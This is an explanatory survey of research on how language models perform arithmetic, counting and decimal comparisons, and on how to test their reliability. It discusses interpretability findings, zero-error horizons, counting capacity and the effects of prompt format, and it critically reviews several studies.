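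When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the answer in that conversation too and found the same features as before. Their explanation is that the model learns to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add through a separate process that adjusts its weights until its answers are correct. A model's account of how it did a sum is therefore poor evidence that it followed a reliable method. Steps that a model writes before its answer can influence that answer because they become part of its input, but Lindsey and colleagues also found written reasoning that did not match the internal calculation.

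The model uses the lookup for 6 and 9 in more than one sum. The same feature is active in tables of costs, astronomical measurements and academic citations. In one citation, the model predicts the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which it can get by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

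This is good evidence for one reusable part of a procedure, but it doesn't show how the model handles every sum. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also say that their published examples are successes, and that these capture only a small part of what the model does.

### Numbers on dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for a more mathematical description of how models add. They tested three open models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

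They found that the models represent a number partly by its size, along a straight line, and partly by its position on several circles. On a circle with period T, the number a has the coordinates

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T).

The important periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so the paper calls the whole structure a generalised helix. Each circle works like a dial with T marks, and adding a number means turning the dial by that many marks. For 36 + 59, the dials read as follows:

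| Marks on the dial | 36 | 59 | After adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The other dials are useful because the marks on the 100-mark dial are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small inaccuracy could turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the dial with 10 marks, neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart and much harder to confuse. Together, the two dials give a rough size and a precise last digit, similar to the two routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

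To test whether the models use this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave them a sum with a different first number, then overwrote the activations for that number with those for the original one. They measured how far this raised the original answer's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. In GPT-J, copying the full activations raised the logit by up to 8.34. Copying only the helix, which has nine components, raised it by 7.21, while using a polynomial description with nine terms raised it by only 3.09.

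They also located the stages of the calculation in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into an answer. They suspect that the model combines the two numbers' helices into one using an identity such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they could not isolate that calculation.

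Even if this account of the procedure is right, GPT-J gets almost one sum in five wrong. A method that is exact in theory can give wrong answers when the model carries it out with noisy numbers. The helix for the sum explained less of the behaviour of Llama3.1-8B, which was the most accurate of the three models.

### A collection of partial rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, with 8 and 70 billion weights. They concluded that the models combine many neurons, each applying a simple rule that narrows down the answer, rather than using a general algorithm or memorised answers. For 226 − 68, one neuron in the smaller Llama responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to patterns such as an even first number.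 The neurons' contributions add up to give 158 the highest score, although no single rule identifies it.

The researchers copied activations from one prompt into another to find the components that matter for arithmetic. In Llama3-8B, these components accounted for 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer. In the layers that produce the answer, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough. An automatic procedure matched 91% of these neurons to at least one recognisable rule.

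The researchers then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. On sums to which the rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it generally fell less on other sums. The model often still got the answer right because other rules also supported that answer.

On the sums the model got wrong, the relevant neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support than on the sums it got right, even though there were more of these neurons on average. A shortage of rules therefore does not seem to explain the errors. If errors arise from such narrow differences, the model can get one sum right and another wrong even when the two look equally easy to a person, so the result on one is weak evidence about the other.

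The two accounts have a lot in common. A rule about a range resembles the straight part of the helix, and a rule about even numbers resembles a dial with two marks. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons with values calculated from helices, the model kept about 75% of its performance. Both studies also find that the MLPs do most of the computation and that a small share of neurons is enough for the arithmetic.

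Researchers disagree about whether the model is using an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic features as one part of a messier mechanism, while Kantamneni and Tegmark think the neurons carry out a definite rotation. The step that turns two helices into one could settle the question, but it remains unexplained. The disagreement matters less for reliability than the papers' titles suggest, because neither account describes a mechanism that adds exactly.

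### Looking one digit ahead

Each answer so far has fitted into a single token. A longer answer takes several, so the model has to anticipate carries from columns it has not reached yet. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes that models look only one column ahead.

To work out the first digit of 147 + 293, a model has to determine whether the tens column produces a carry. The tens digits add up to 13, so it does, whatever the ones digits are, and the first digit is 4. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so they produce a carry only if the ones column does. It does, because 7 + 5 = 12, and the correct answer is 402. A model that checks for a carry using only the tens digits can't determine whether the first digit is 3 or 4.

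The researchers tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit per token, on 100 sums of each kind. The table shows how often the first digit was right.

| Kind of sum | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% |
| Carry into the tens only | 236 + 125 | 100% | 99% |
| Carry out of the tens | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% |
| Tens add up to 9, carry from the ones | 246 + 155 | 77% | 81% |
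| Tens add up to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | 71% | 86% |

The models make errors where the proposal predicts, but fewer than it predicts. If they had no information about the ones column, they would have to guess in the last two rows and would be right about half the time.

The paper also calculates that a one-digit look-ahead would get the first digit right in 97.4% of random sums, close to the 94.6% to 98.0% that it measured. But this treats all 19 possible column totals, from 0 to 18, as equally likely. With random digits, 9 is the most common total, occurring 10% of the time, so guessing in those cases would give 95% accuracy. Three of the four measured figures are clearly higher than that, so these models seem to look ahead beyond one column, but poorly.

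Baeumel and colleagues also used probes. While Mistral and Gemma were producing the first digit, the probes could read the last digit of the answer less than 24% of the time, compared with about 10% by chance. The researchers did not overwrite any activations, so their evidence about the mechanism is less direct than that of the other studies.

Llama-3-8B writes up to three digits in one token. It got all 200 sums of the two difficult kinds right, but it had trouble at the boundary between tokens. In 111,382 + 111,634, for example, a carry from the tens has to pass through a hundreds column that adds up to 9 before it reaches the first token of the answer. On sums like this, accuracy on the last digit of that token dropped sharply. This could explain why nearly all of GPT-3.5's few remaining errors in Singh and Strouse's study were off by one in the last digit of a token.

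A limited look-ahead also makes adding several numbers at once harder, because the carries can be larger and more column totals leave the carry uncertain. After seeing one solved example, the three models got between 96.5% and 99.9% of sums with two three-digit numbers right, but only between 44% and 60% with four numbers.

No column in 4,827 + 3,695 has digits that add up to 9, so a model that used only the next column to the right to predict each carry could also get the sum right.

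### Reading an error before it appears

If a model's activations contain traces of the correct answer even when it is about to write a wrong one, a monitor might catch the mistake. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested this in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, using 800 three-digit sums, about half of which Gemma 2 2B got wrong. They focused on the first digit of the answer, where most of the errors occurred.

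Probes on the later layers predicted the digit that the model was about to write with about 92% accuracy. Other probes identified the correct digit with over 90% accuracy, whether or not the model was going to write it. Comparing the outputs of the two kinds of probe, or training a probe to predict errors directly, distinguished right answers from wrong ones with more than 90% accuracy, and close to 95% in some versions.

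A probe might have learned to do the addition itself. To check, Sun and colleagues showed that probes could already read the digits of both original numbers in layer 5, with accuracies of 88% to 100%, but could not read the correct sum well until much later layers. This suggests that the model itself works out at least partial information about the answer and sometimes fails to use it. The researchers do not claim that the model has a clean copy of the right answer.

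The same probes were still over 80% accurate on the intermediate steps of word problems. When the researchers had the model redo the steps that the probes flagged, it corrected up to 11% of its wrong steps without making any correct ones wrong.

The 90% figure comes from a test in which half the answers were wrong, so it would be misleading for a more accurate model. Suppose a detector is right 90% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers, and the model gets 1% of its sums wrong. In 10,000 sums, the detector would flag 90 of the 100 errors, but also 990 of the 9,900 correct answers, so only about 8% of its warnings would be correct. The warnings could help in choosing which sums to recalculate, but a sum without a warning could still be wrong.

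### Writing an exact circuit into the weights

A programmer can put a known procedure into a model instead of finding out what training has produced. Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, did this with two open models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B. He calculated the weights of an arithmetic circuit from formulas, without any training, and added them alongside the existing weights. He added 1.33 million non-zero weights to Granite and 2.39 million to Qwen, less than 0.06% of each model's total. The circuit detects a supported calculation, supplies the digits of the answer and then switches off.

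Sah tested the circuit on 1,200 additions, subtractions and multiplications of numbers with up to six digits. In BF16, the 16-bit format that many language models use, the circuit got 99.17% right in Granite and 100% in Qwen. Without it, Granite got 15.7% right and Qwen got 47.3%.

Granite's remaining errors show how rounding can spoil an exact method. A column in long multiplication can contain several products, so its total can be much larger than when adding two numbers. The circuit finds the carry by comparing this total with thresholds half a unit below each multiple of ten. For example, a total of 69 should carry 6, but the circuit carries 7 once the total passes 69.5.

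BF16 keeps only eight significant binary digits, so between 64 and 128 it can represent only multiples of 0.5. Each column total comes from many rounded operations, and Sah observed errors of 0.12 to 0.50 for totals between 32 and 81. An error of half a unit is enough to bring 69 to the threshold and change the carry, and the model then uses the wrong carry as if it were exact.

Sah traced the errors in detail for a version of the Granite circuit that writes one digit per token. Five of its seven wrong answers came from this kind of rounding, and all five were multiplications. For −348 × 29, it gave −9,082 instead of −10,092. Sah could guarantee a BF16 rounding error below half a unit only for totals up to 28. Adding two digits and a carry never gives more than 19, which is consistent with none of the five errors being additions. Qwen avoided these errors because its circuit receives each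 digit separately, while Granite's has to extract digits from chunks of up to three digits.

In the more precise FP32 format, the worst possible rounding error is below 0.15 for every column total up to 81, so it can't change a carry. Running just the added circuit in FP32, with the rest of the model still in BF16, gave 100% on both models. (Rounding in BF16 can also make an ordinary model's answers differ between machines, as a later section explains.)

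An exact circuit doesn't guarantee that the user sees the right answer. For 10 + −8, the circuit in Qwen correctly produced 2 and switched off, but the language model then added a 0, so the visible answer was 20. When Sah scored the number that appeared in the text, accuracy in BF16 was 97.08% for Granite and 99.50% for Qwen. Most of the errors come from what the language model writes after the circuit has finished.

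### From mechanisms to better tests

The most practical benefit of knowing how a model has learned to do arithmetic is knowing which sums to test. Suppose a model makes mistakes only when the tens digits of a three-digit sum add up to 9, and gets 75% of those sums right, roughly as Mistral-7B did. It would have a 47% chance of getting 30 random sums all correct, because only about three of them would be of this kind. If all 30 were, its chance of a perfect score would be about 0.02%.

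A proof about the mechanism can cover sums that nobody has tried. Sah's bound for FP32, for example, holds for every column total in its range. None of the studies of learned arithmetic offers anything similar. They describe the main parts of a calculation, identified mostly through experiments on sums that the model gets right. An explanation that covers 96% of a model's performance does not rule out errors in the remaining 4%.

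It is also unclear how far these findings apply to larger models. Most of the models studied have between 2 and 8 billion weights, probably far fewer than today's leading models. There is some evidence that the mechanisms persist. Nikankin and colleagues found that switching off the relevant neurons also reduced accuracy in the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3. Claude Opus 4.1, a much more capable model, still made most of its errors at close carries. But Baeumel and colleagues did not test whether larger models look further ahead, and Kantamneni and Tegmark expect models with other sizes or tokenizers to add somewhat differently.

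The small-model account can't fully explain the addition scores from October 2026. In a random hundred-digit sum, about ten columns add up to 9. A model that wrote the answer directly, and got the next digit right in 80% of those cases, would get the whole sum right only about 14% of the time. The three frontier models in Mohsenvand's test made no errors at that length. Written reasoning could explain this, because a model that records each carry doesn't need to look far ahead. It would still have to do each small step internally, perhaps with the same kinds of lookups and estimates, but none of these studies examined a frontier model as it reasoned through a long sum.

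## Looking for the smallest problem a model gets wrong

A tester who doesn't know how a model calculates can still try every small problem in order until the model gets one wrong. For multiplication, this means starting with 1 × 1, then trying every product whose larger factor is 2, then 3, and so on. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, did this with GPT-5.2, which was then OpenAI's flagship model. GPT-5.2 got every product of two whole numbers from 1 to 126 right, but for 127 × 82 it answered 10,314 instead of 10,414.

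Sato calls the largest size up to which a model makes no errors its zero-error horizon. GPT-5.2's horizon for multiplication is therefore 126.

### How the search works

The tester first fixes the model, the kind of problem and the exact prompt, and chooses a measure of size. Let B_n be the set of all problems of size n, and T_n the set of all problems of size n or less. Let C be the set of problems that the model answers correctly under greedy decoding. The zero-error horizon (ZEH) is

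ZEH = max{n : T_n ⊆ C},

which is the largest n for which the model gets every problem in T_n right. To find it, the tester works through B_1, B_2, B_3 and so on, and stops at the first size that contains an error. Because the test covers every problem within the horizon, the tester doesn't need a confidence bound there, as a random sample would.

For multiplication, Sato measures size by the larger factor, so T_n contains n² ordered pairs. Two other tasks use strings of characters and measure size by length. In the parity task, the model has to say whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or odd number of 1s. In the bracket task, it has to say whether every opening bracket has a matching closing one. For both, T_n contains 2^(n+1) − 2 strings. The fourth task is graph colouring, where size is the number of nodes. A graph is a set of nodes, some of them joined by lines. The model has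 to find the smallest number of colours needed so that no two joined nodes have the same colour.

| Task | GPT-5.2's horizon | Problems within it | Error at the next size | Correct answer | GPT-5.2's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 126 | 15,876 | 127 × 82 | 10,414 | 10,314 |
| Parity | 4 | 30 | 11000 | even | odd |
| Brackets | 10 | 2,046 | five opening, then six closing | not balanced | balanced |
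| Graph colouring | 4 | 75 | five nodes, four lines | 2 | 3 |

The third column follows from the definitions (for graphs, it counts different numberings of the nodes separately). It shows that horizons are not comparable across tasks, since the parity horizon of 4 is based on 30 correct answers and the multiplication horizon on almost 16,000.

None of the four failed problems looks difficult to a person. The string 11000 contains two 1s. A string of eleven brackets can't be balanced, because balanced strings have an even length. In the graph, node 1 is connected to nodes 2, 4 and 5, and node 2 is also connected to node 3, so nodes 1 and 3 can share one colour and the other three can share another.

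The wrong product is exactly 100 too small. Someone working on paper would get 10,314 by adding 127 × 80 = 10,160 to 127 × 2 = 254 and forgetting to carry the 1 from the tens column, but that doesn't show that GPT-5.2 made the same mistake. Tokenization may be part of the difficulty with parity. GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes. If GPT-5.2's does the same, the model receives 11000 as the tokens 110 and 00, and has to have learned how many 1s each token contains.

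### Was reasoning switched on?

GPT-5.2 almost certainly gave all four answers without reasoning first. Sato's definition requires greedy decoding, which a user of OpenAI's programming interface would request by setting the temperature to zero. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-5.2*, the model accepts a temperature setting only when its reasoning effort is "none", which is the default. Sato published commands for repeating the multiplication, parity and bracket failures, but none for graph colouring, so the definition is the only evidence that the model answered that problem without reasoning.

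Sato also tried the bracket string in the web interface on 22 January 2026, with reasoning on. GPT-5.2 often called the string balanced there too, but its answers varied between attempts, and Sato gives no error rate. He reports no test with reasoning for the other three tasks. The horizons in the table therefore apply to GPT-5.2 when it answers immediately, and they could be quite different when it reasons first.

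### Equal accuracy, different horizons

Sato's most detailed results are for Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. He tested seven sizes, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights, on all 9,801 products from 1 × 1 to 99 × 99, and measured each model's horizon with five prompts. The last five columns of the table give these horizons, each labelled with how the prompt phrased the question.

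| Model | Accuracy up to 99 × 99 | "a*b=" | "Compute a x b" | "What is the product of a and b?" | "Evaluate: a * b" | "a x b = ?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 55.0% | 0 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5B | 75.9% | 20 | 16 | 10 | 16 | 14 |
| 3B | 79.3% | 15 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| 7B | 93.2% | 22 | 22 | 22 | 21 | 22 |
| 14B | 97.1% | 26 | 41 | 41 | 31 | 43 |
| 32B | 98.6% | 33 | 46 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
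| 72B | 98.6% | 42 | 40 | 40 | 45 | 43 |

The two largest models got 140 and 141 products wrong, so their accuracy is almost the same. But with the first prompt, the 32B model already fails at 34 × 29, answering 1,006 instead of 986, while the 72B model gets everything up to 42 × 42 right. The accuracy figures alone would not show that someone who only multiplies numbers below 40 has a reason to prefer the larger model.

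The horizon also gives some information about where the errors are. If the 72B model's 141 errors were scattered at random over the 9,801 products, there would be about an even chance of finding at least one in the 7 × 7 table. Its horizon is 42, so every error involves a number larger than 42.

Average accuracy can mislead even more when one answer is much more common than the other. Of the 2,046 bracket strings with up to ten characters, only 64 are balanced. A program that always answers "not balanced" would be 96.9% accurate on these strings, but its horizon would be 1, because it fails on the two-character string "()".

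Accuracy also depends on the range the tester picks. Sato points out that the 7B and 72B models look almost equally good on products up to 20 × 20 or 50 × 50, but up to 99 × 99 the 7B model makes 668 errors and the 72B model makes 141. He argues that the horizon avoids this arbitrary choice because the model's own errors determine the range, but it does so only partly, since the tester still has to choose how to measure size. If size were the number of digits in the larger factor, every model from 1.5B to 72B would have the same horizon, 1.

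Sato reads the Qwen2.5 results as evidence that larger models rely less on memorised products and more on rules. In the smallest model, 58% of wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 no larger than 100, compared with 90% in the largest. The correlation between getting a product right and how often it appears in a large collection of web text also fell, from 0.27 to 0.04. Part of that fall is to be expected, because a model that is nearly always right leaves little variation to explain. A model would also make errors in multiples of ten if, instead of doing long multiplication, it combined a rough estimate of the answer's size with an exact last digit, as Lindsey and colleagues found Claude 3.5 Haiku does for addition.

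### One horizon per prompt

Changing the prompt from "a*b=" to "a x b = ?" raised the 14B model's horizon from 26 to 43. With "Compute a x b", the second-largest model, 32B, had a higher horizon (46) than the largest, 72B (40). The 72B model does better with the other four prompts, so the overall ranking is probably right, but a tester who had used only the "Compute" prompt would have ranked the 32B model higher.

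A problem within the horizon for one prompt may therefore be outside it for another. For safety-critical work, Sato recommends measuring with several prompts and using the lowest result, which would be 33 for the 32B model and 40 for the 72B model. This is sensible, but all five prompts are short and contain only the multiplication. If 38 × 27 comes up halfway through a long conversation about invoices, the input is very different, and the horizon could be lower than for any of the five prompts.

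### Is one error too few to go on?

The horizon depends entirely on the first failure. In Sato's example, a model has a horizon of 100, but a slightly modified version that makes one mistake at size 10 has a horizon of 9, even if it is otherwise just as good. Sato argues that a measure meant to warn people should be very sensitive to a single failure, and that accuracy is not sensitive enough for this purpose.

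That is a good defence of the horizon as an alarm, but a weaker defence of using it to rank models or decide what to use them for, because it doesn't show how often a model fails beyond it. Outside the 42 × 42 table, Qwen2.5-72B still got 98.2% of the remaining products up to 99 × 99 right. A shopper could live with that error rate, but an accountant probably could not.

Anyone can check a single failure, which gives it a practical advantage over a percentage. A reader who doubts that GPT-5.2 gets 127 × 82 wrong can run the command, and a tester can look at the reply to make sure the grading script didn't misread a correct answer.

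### Exhaustive tests and random samples

Suppose 127 × 82 were the only product up to 127 × 127 that GPT-5.2 got wrong. A random sample of 300 of these 16,129 products would include it less than 2% of the time. The tester would usually see a perfect score and conclude, correctly, that accuracy is probably above 99%, but only testing every product is sure to find an error this rare.

But exhaustive tests soon become impossible. There are about a million products with factors up to 999, which is still manageable, but about a trillion with factors up to 999,999. For parity, each extra character doubles the number of strings, and there are over two billion with up to 30 characters. The sums of ten-digit numbers in the first section can only be tested by sampling.

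Sato offers a partial solution. He gives the model the whole equation, such as 28 × 43 = 1204, instead of letting it write the answer, and checks in a single pass whether it would have chosen each digit of the answer. If a mismatch might only be a difference in format, such as a comma in "1,204", the program lets the model answer normally. The program also processes the shared beginnings of prompts only once. These changes and some other savings made the search 6 to 11 times faster for the Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights.

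A tenfold speed-up lets the tester search only about 3.2 times as far for multiplication (the square root of 10) and about three characters further for parity. Sato acknowledges that faster testing can't keep up with the growing number of problems, and expects a real solution to need mathematical proofs.

Small classes are still worth testing, because small problems turn up inside larger ones. A model that works through a long calculation in writing may have to multiply two-digit numbers, and one wrong product can make the final answer wrong. A tester can check every two-digit product and use random samples for the longer calculations.

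Sato also tested the models without tools. He accepts that a model with a calculator might have an infinite horizon for multiplication, but argues that it can still fail to use the calculator or mishandle the result.

### Counting past the first mistake

Counting identical items suits an exhaustive search because there is only one list of each length, so a tester can cover every length up to 100 with 100 questions. Tianxiang Dai and Jonathan Fan at Stanford have used this task to test far more models than Sato did, with tools switched off.

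In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan defined "stable counting capacity" as the longest range of lengths over which a model counts a list such as "a, a, a" with little error. They started with 16 lists of around 32 items, with lengths drawn at random from within 20% of that number. If the answers were off by less than 5% of 32 on average, they moved on to longer lists. When a model failed on longer lists, they narrowed down the limit between the longest length it had passed and the shortest it had failed. If it failed at the starting length, they recorded its capacity as below 32. The first version of the paper, from May 2026, covered 126 model variants, and every one had a limit far below the amount of text it could accept. Because the test allows small errors, a model that miscounted every list of about 100 items by four would still pass, so stable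 counting capacity can't be read as a zero-error horizon.

The revised version counts only exact answers. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models about one list of each length, starting from a single item. They ran many of the models both with and without reasoning, which gave 296 measurements. Sato stopped at the first error, but Dai and Fan continued past it. They defined a model's counting capacity as the length that best divides its results into shorter lists, where it is right more than half the time, and longer lists, where it is right less than half the time.

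They had a reason to keep testing after the model's first mistake, because in 284 of the 296 measurements it gave a correct answer at some greater length. A single later success is weak evidence that the first mistake was an isolated slip, but the full results support this reading. Accuracy typically stayed near 100% and then fell from above 80% to below 20% over a range only about a tenth as long as the capacity.

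The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on. The table shows some of the models tested with reasoning both on and off.

| Model | Capacity without reasoning | Capacity with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.2 | 113 | 152 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |

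Newer models do not always count further than older ones. The capacity of Anthropic's Opus models dropped from about 620 to about 160 between versions 4.6 and 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Sol does not count as far as GPT-5.4. Across all models, the median capacity rose from 35 for the 2023 releases to 56 for those of 2026, although only four models are from 2023.

Reasoning made surprisingly little difference. Across 77 models that could run with or without it, the median change was zero, though the median model used 224 times as many tokens with it. Dai and Fan suggest that written notes don't help because the items are identical. A model can note that it has reached 40, but nothing in the list shows which item was the fortieth. In long addition, each column has its own digits, which may be why written steps help more there.

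As with Sato's prompts, small changes in the input affected the results. Claude Sonnet 5 could count up to 89 letters when they were separated by commas, but only 19 when they were separated by the section sign (§). The models' ranking was still fairly stable. Across 16 models and 11 ways of writing the list, differences between models accounted for about three quarters of the variation in capacity on a logarithmic scale.

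Repeated runs also varied, even at temperature zero. Five scans of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at this setting gave capacities from 370 to 424, and whether it answered correctly at a given length changed between scans about as often as chance would predict. This is a problem for the zero-error horizon, which is defined as if each problem is either in C or not. If a company's servers return different answers to the same question, a second search may stop earlier or later than the first. Counting capacity is less sensitive to this because it uses all the answers, but Dai and Fan still warn that one scan can differ from others of the same model by 20 to 30%. Claude Opus 5's two results differ by about that much.

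GPT-5.2 can count more than a hundred letters but can't reliably tell whether 11000 contains an even number of 1s. These results are compatible because counting capacity measures the point at which a model stops being right most of the time, while the horizon is where it first makes a mistake. The tasks also differ, since the letters in the list are separated from each other, unlike the digits in 11000.

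### More recent scores

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models get over 90% of three-digit products right without reasoning, but even frontier models cannot do five-digit products that way. These figures, from July 2026, are consistent with Sato's result, because a model may well make its first error just above 126 and still get most three-digit products right. Immediate answers are still unsuitable for anyone who needs a hundred such products without a single mistake.

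The revised catalogue includes counting results for several more models released in 2026, among them Claude Fable 5, with a capacity of 317, and Gemini 3.7 Flash, with 352. It includes none of the three frontier models that Mohsenvand tested on addition in October. When Gemini 3.7 Flash miscounts beyond its capacity, its answer is often exactly 100 too low, as in 32 of 47 errors in one test. The last digit is usually still right, so checking only that digit would miss most of these errors.

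Objects in a picture are harder to count than items in a list, at least for this model. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) measured how many dots in an image models can count exactly at least 80% of the time. The limit was about 150 dots for Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 6 for the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B. Sato's January result still appears to be the latest on parity.

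## Which is larger, 9.8 or 9.11

Each problem in Sato's search had one right answer, but the answer to this question depends on what the numbers stand for. As decimals, 9.8 is larger, because it has 80 hundredths after the point and 9.11 has only 11. As software versions, 9.11 comes later, because the part after the point counts releases and 11 comes after 8. 9.11 also comes later if the numbers are chapter and verse, or if they are dates, whether the writer puts the month first or second.

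The word "larger" suggests that the numbers are decimals, since people usually call a software version "newer" or "later". Without further context, 9.8 is the sensible answer and 9.11 is an error, although 9.11 would be right if the numbers were software versions.

Many correct comparisons don't show whether a model read the numbers as decimals or as version numbers. The two readings always agree if both numbers have the same number of decimal places, as prices do. They can disagree if one number has one decimal place, from 9.1 to 9.9, and the other has two, from 9.10 to 9.99. There are 810 such pairs. The number with two decimal places is always the later version, but as a decimal it is larger in 441 pairs, equal in 9 and smaller in 360. A model that read every decimal as a version number would still pick the larger number in more than half of these pairs.

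### Other sums that depend on context

| Question | Answer in one context | Answer in another |
|---|---|---|
| 9 + 5 | 14, as an ordinary sum | 2, on a twelve-hour clock |
| 1 + 1 | 2, in ordinary notation | 10, in binary |
| Twice 1.234 | 2.468, if the point marks decimals | 2,468, if it separates thousands |
| 3 metres + 50 centimetres | 3.5, in metres | 350, in centimetres |

A twelve-hour clock starts again after 12, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 14 − 12 = 2 o'clock. Binary has only the digits 0 and 1, so the number two in binary is 10, meaning one two and no ones, which is the same quantity in a different notation. German and Spanish writers often use the point to separate thousands, so 1.234 has two readings that differ by a factor of a thousand. A thousands point has three digits after it, so 1.23 can only be a decimal. A tester who tries only prices would miss this problem too.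 In the last row, adding the numbers without their units gives 53, which is wrong in both units.

In all these cases the question has more than one reading. Other questions have a clear meaning but omit a fact needed to answer them. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) calls the first kind of request ambiguous and the second underspecified. Ambiguity is often easier to notice because the wording supports each reading, whereas nothing in the text shows that a fact is missing. A model can assume a value for the missing fact without saying so and give a confident answer.

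Stating the context doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, asked GPT-4 and other models of the time to add two-digit numbers in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16 as well as in base 10. The base determines when a column carries. For 25 + 36, the last column adds up to eleven, and the answers are:

| Base | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
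| 25 + 36 | 63 | 62 | 61 | 60 | 5B |

Base 16 needs extra digits, such as B for eleven. GPT-4 did substantially worse in the other bases than in base 10. To check that a model had understood the instruction, Wu and colleagues also asked it for the number after a given one. In base 9, for example, 20 comes after 18. They concluded that the models relied partly on procedures specific to base 10.

These results are from 2023, but they show how to choose informative test questions. The sum 21 + 34 is 55 in all five bases because no column reaches eight, so a correct answer can't show whether the model followed the instruction.

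### One question in three prompt formats

A model's answer can also change when the wording of the question stays the same. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" He varied only the text around the question and ran each version 1,000 times with greedy decoding.

| Format | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
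| Question followed by "Answer:" | 0% |
| Question between "Q:" and "A:" | 100% |
| Official chat template, with markers for each speaker's turn | 95% or 100%, depending on the passage |

Developers intend people to use the model with the chat template, so the error appeared in ordinary use. A tester who tried only the "Answer:" format would have missed it.

Sandoval then looked for where in the model the prompt format changed the answer. The model has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads, which copy information between tokens. He ran the "Answer:" prompt and recorded the output of the attention heads in layer 10. He then ran the "Q:" prompt and replaced that layer's attention output with the recording, at the token positions that both prompts had. The rest of the model ran normally, and the answer changed from 9.11 to 9.8 in all 1,000 runs. When he did the reverse, putting the output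 from the "Q:" prompt into the "Answer:" prompt, the model gave the wrong answer every time.

Transplanting the attention output in layer 9 or 11 instead did not repair the answer, and transplanting entire layers made the model write gibberish. If the result is right, the attention heads in layer 10 pass on something about the format that decides the answer to this question. That wouldn't show that they contain a general procedure for comparing decimals, or that the transplant would repair one.

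### How much the study supports

Sandoval's 95% confidence interval of 99.7% to 100% for the repair would be correct for 1,000 independent questions, but the test repeated one question 1,000 times. Because the decoding was greedy, those runs amount to roughly one observation per format.

His test of other numbers is more informative. It used five pairs, and in all of them the decimal and version readings disagree.

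| Pair | "Answer:" format | "Q:" format | Transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | right | wrong | repaired the answer |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | right | right | not needed |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | right | right | not needed |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | right | right | not needed |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | unclear | wrong | did not repair it |

Only two pairs showed the error, and the transplant repaired one of them. The paper nevertheless says the transplant works whenever the error appears and puts this at 80% of the pairs. The 80% may come from adding the repaired pair to the three that were already right, but those three don't test the repair.

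The table also shows that a few correct answers are weak evidence about the next one. Someone who tested the "Q:" format on 8.7 and 8.12 would have seen a correct answer and might reasonably have expected the same for 9.8 and 9.11. Even a tester who saw all three correct answers could put a lower bound of only 37% on the success rate, using the formula in the first section, and that bound would hold only if the tester had drawn the pairs at random.

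The study's most striking claim is that only even-numbered heads matter. According to the paper, any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads repair the answer completely, seven never do, and odd-numbered heads never help. There are good reasons to doubt this:

- The introduction also states that the repair needs all 32 heads and that no smaller set has any effect. A figure caption credits each even-numbered head with a 100% success rate on its own.
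- Sandoval describes testing every combination of one to 16 heads within each group, 50 times each. That makes about 6.6 million runs. The paper puts the whole project at four to five hours of computing, with one prompt at a time, which would require more than 360 runs per second.
- Heads have no natural order. Engineers could renumber them without changing what the model does, so it would be surprising if training had sorted them into odd and even.

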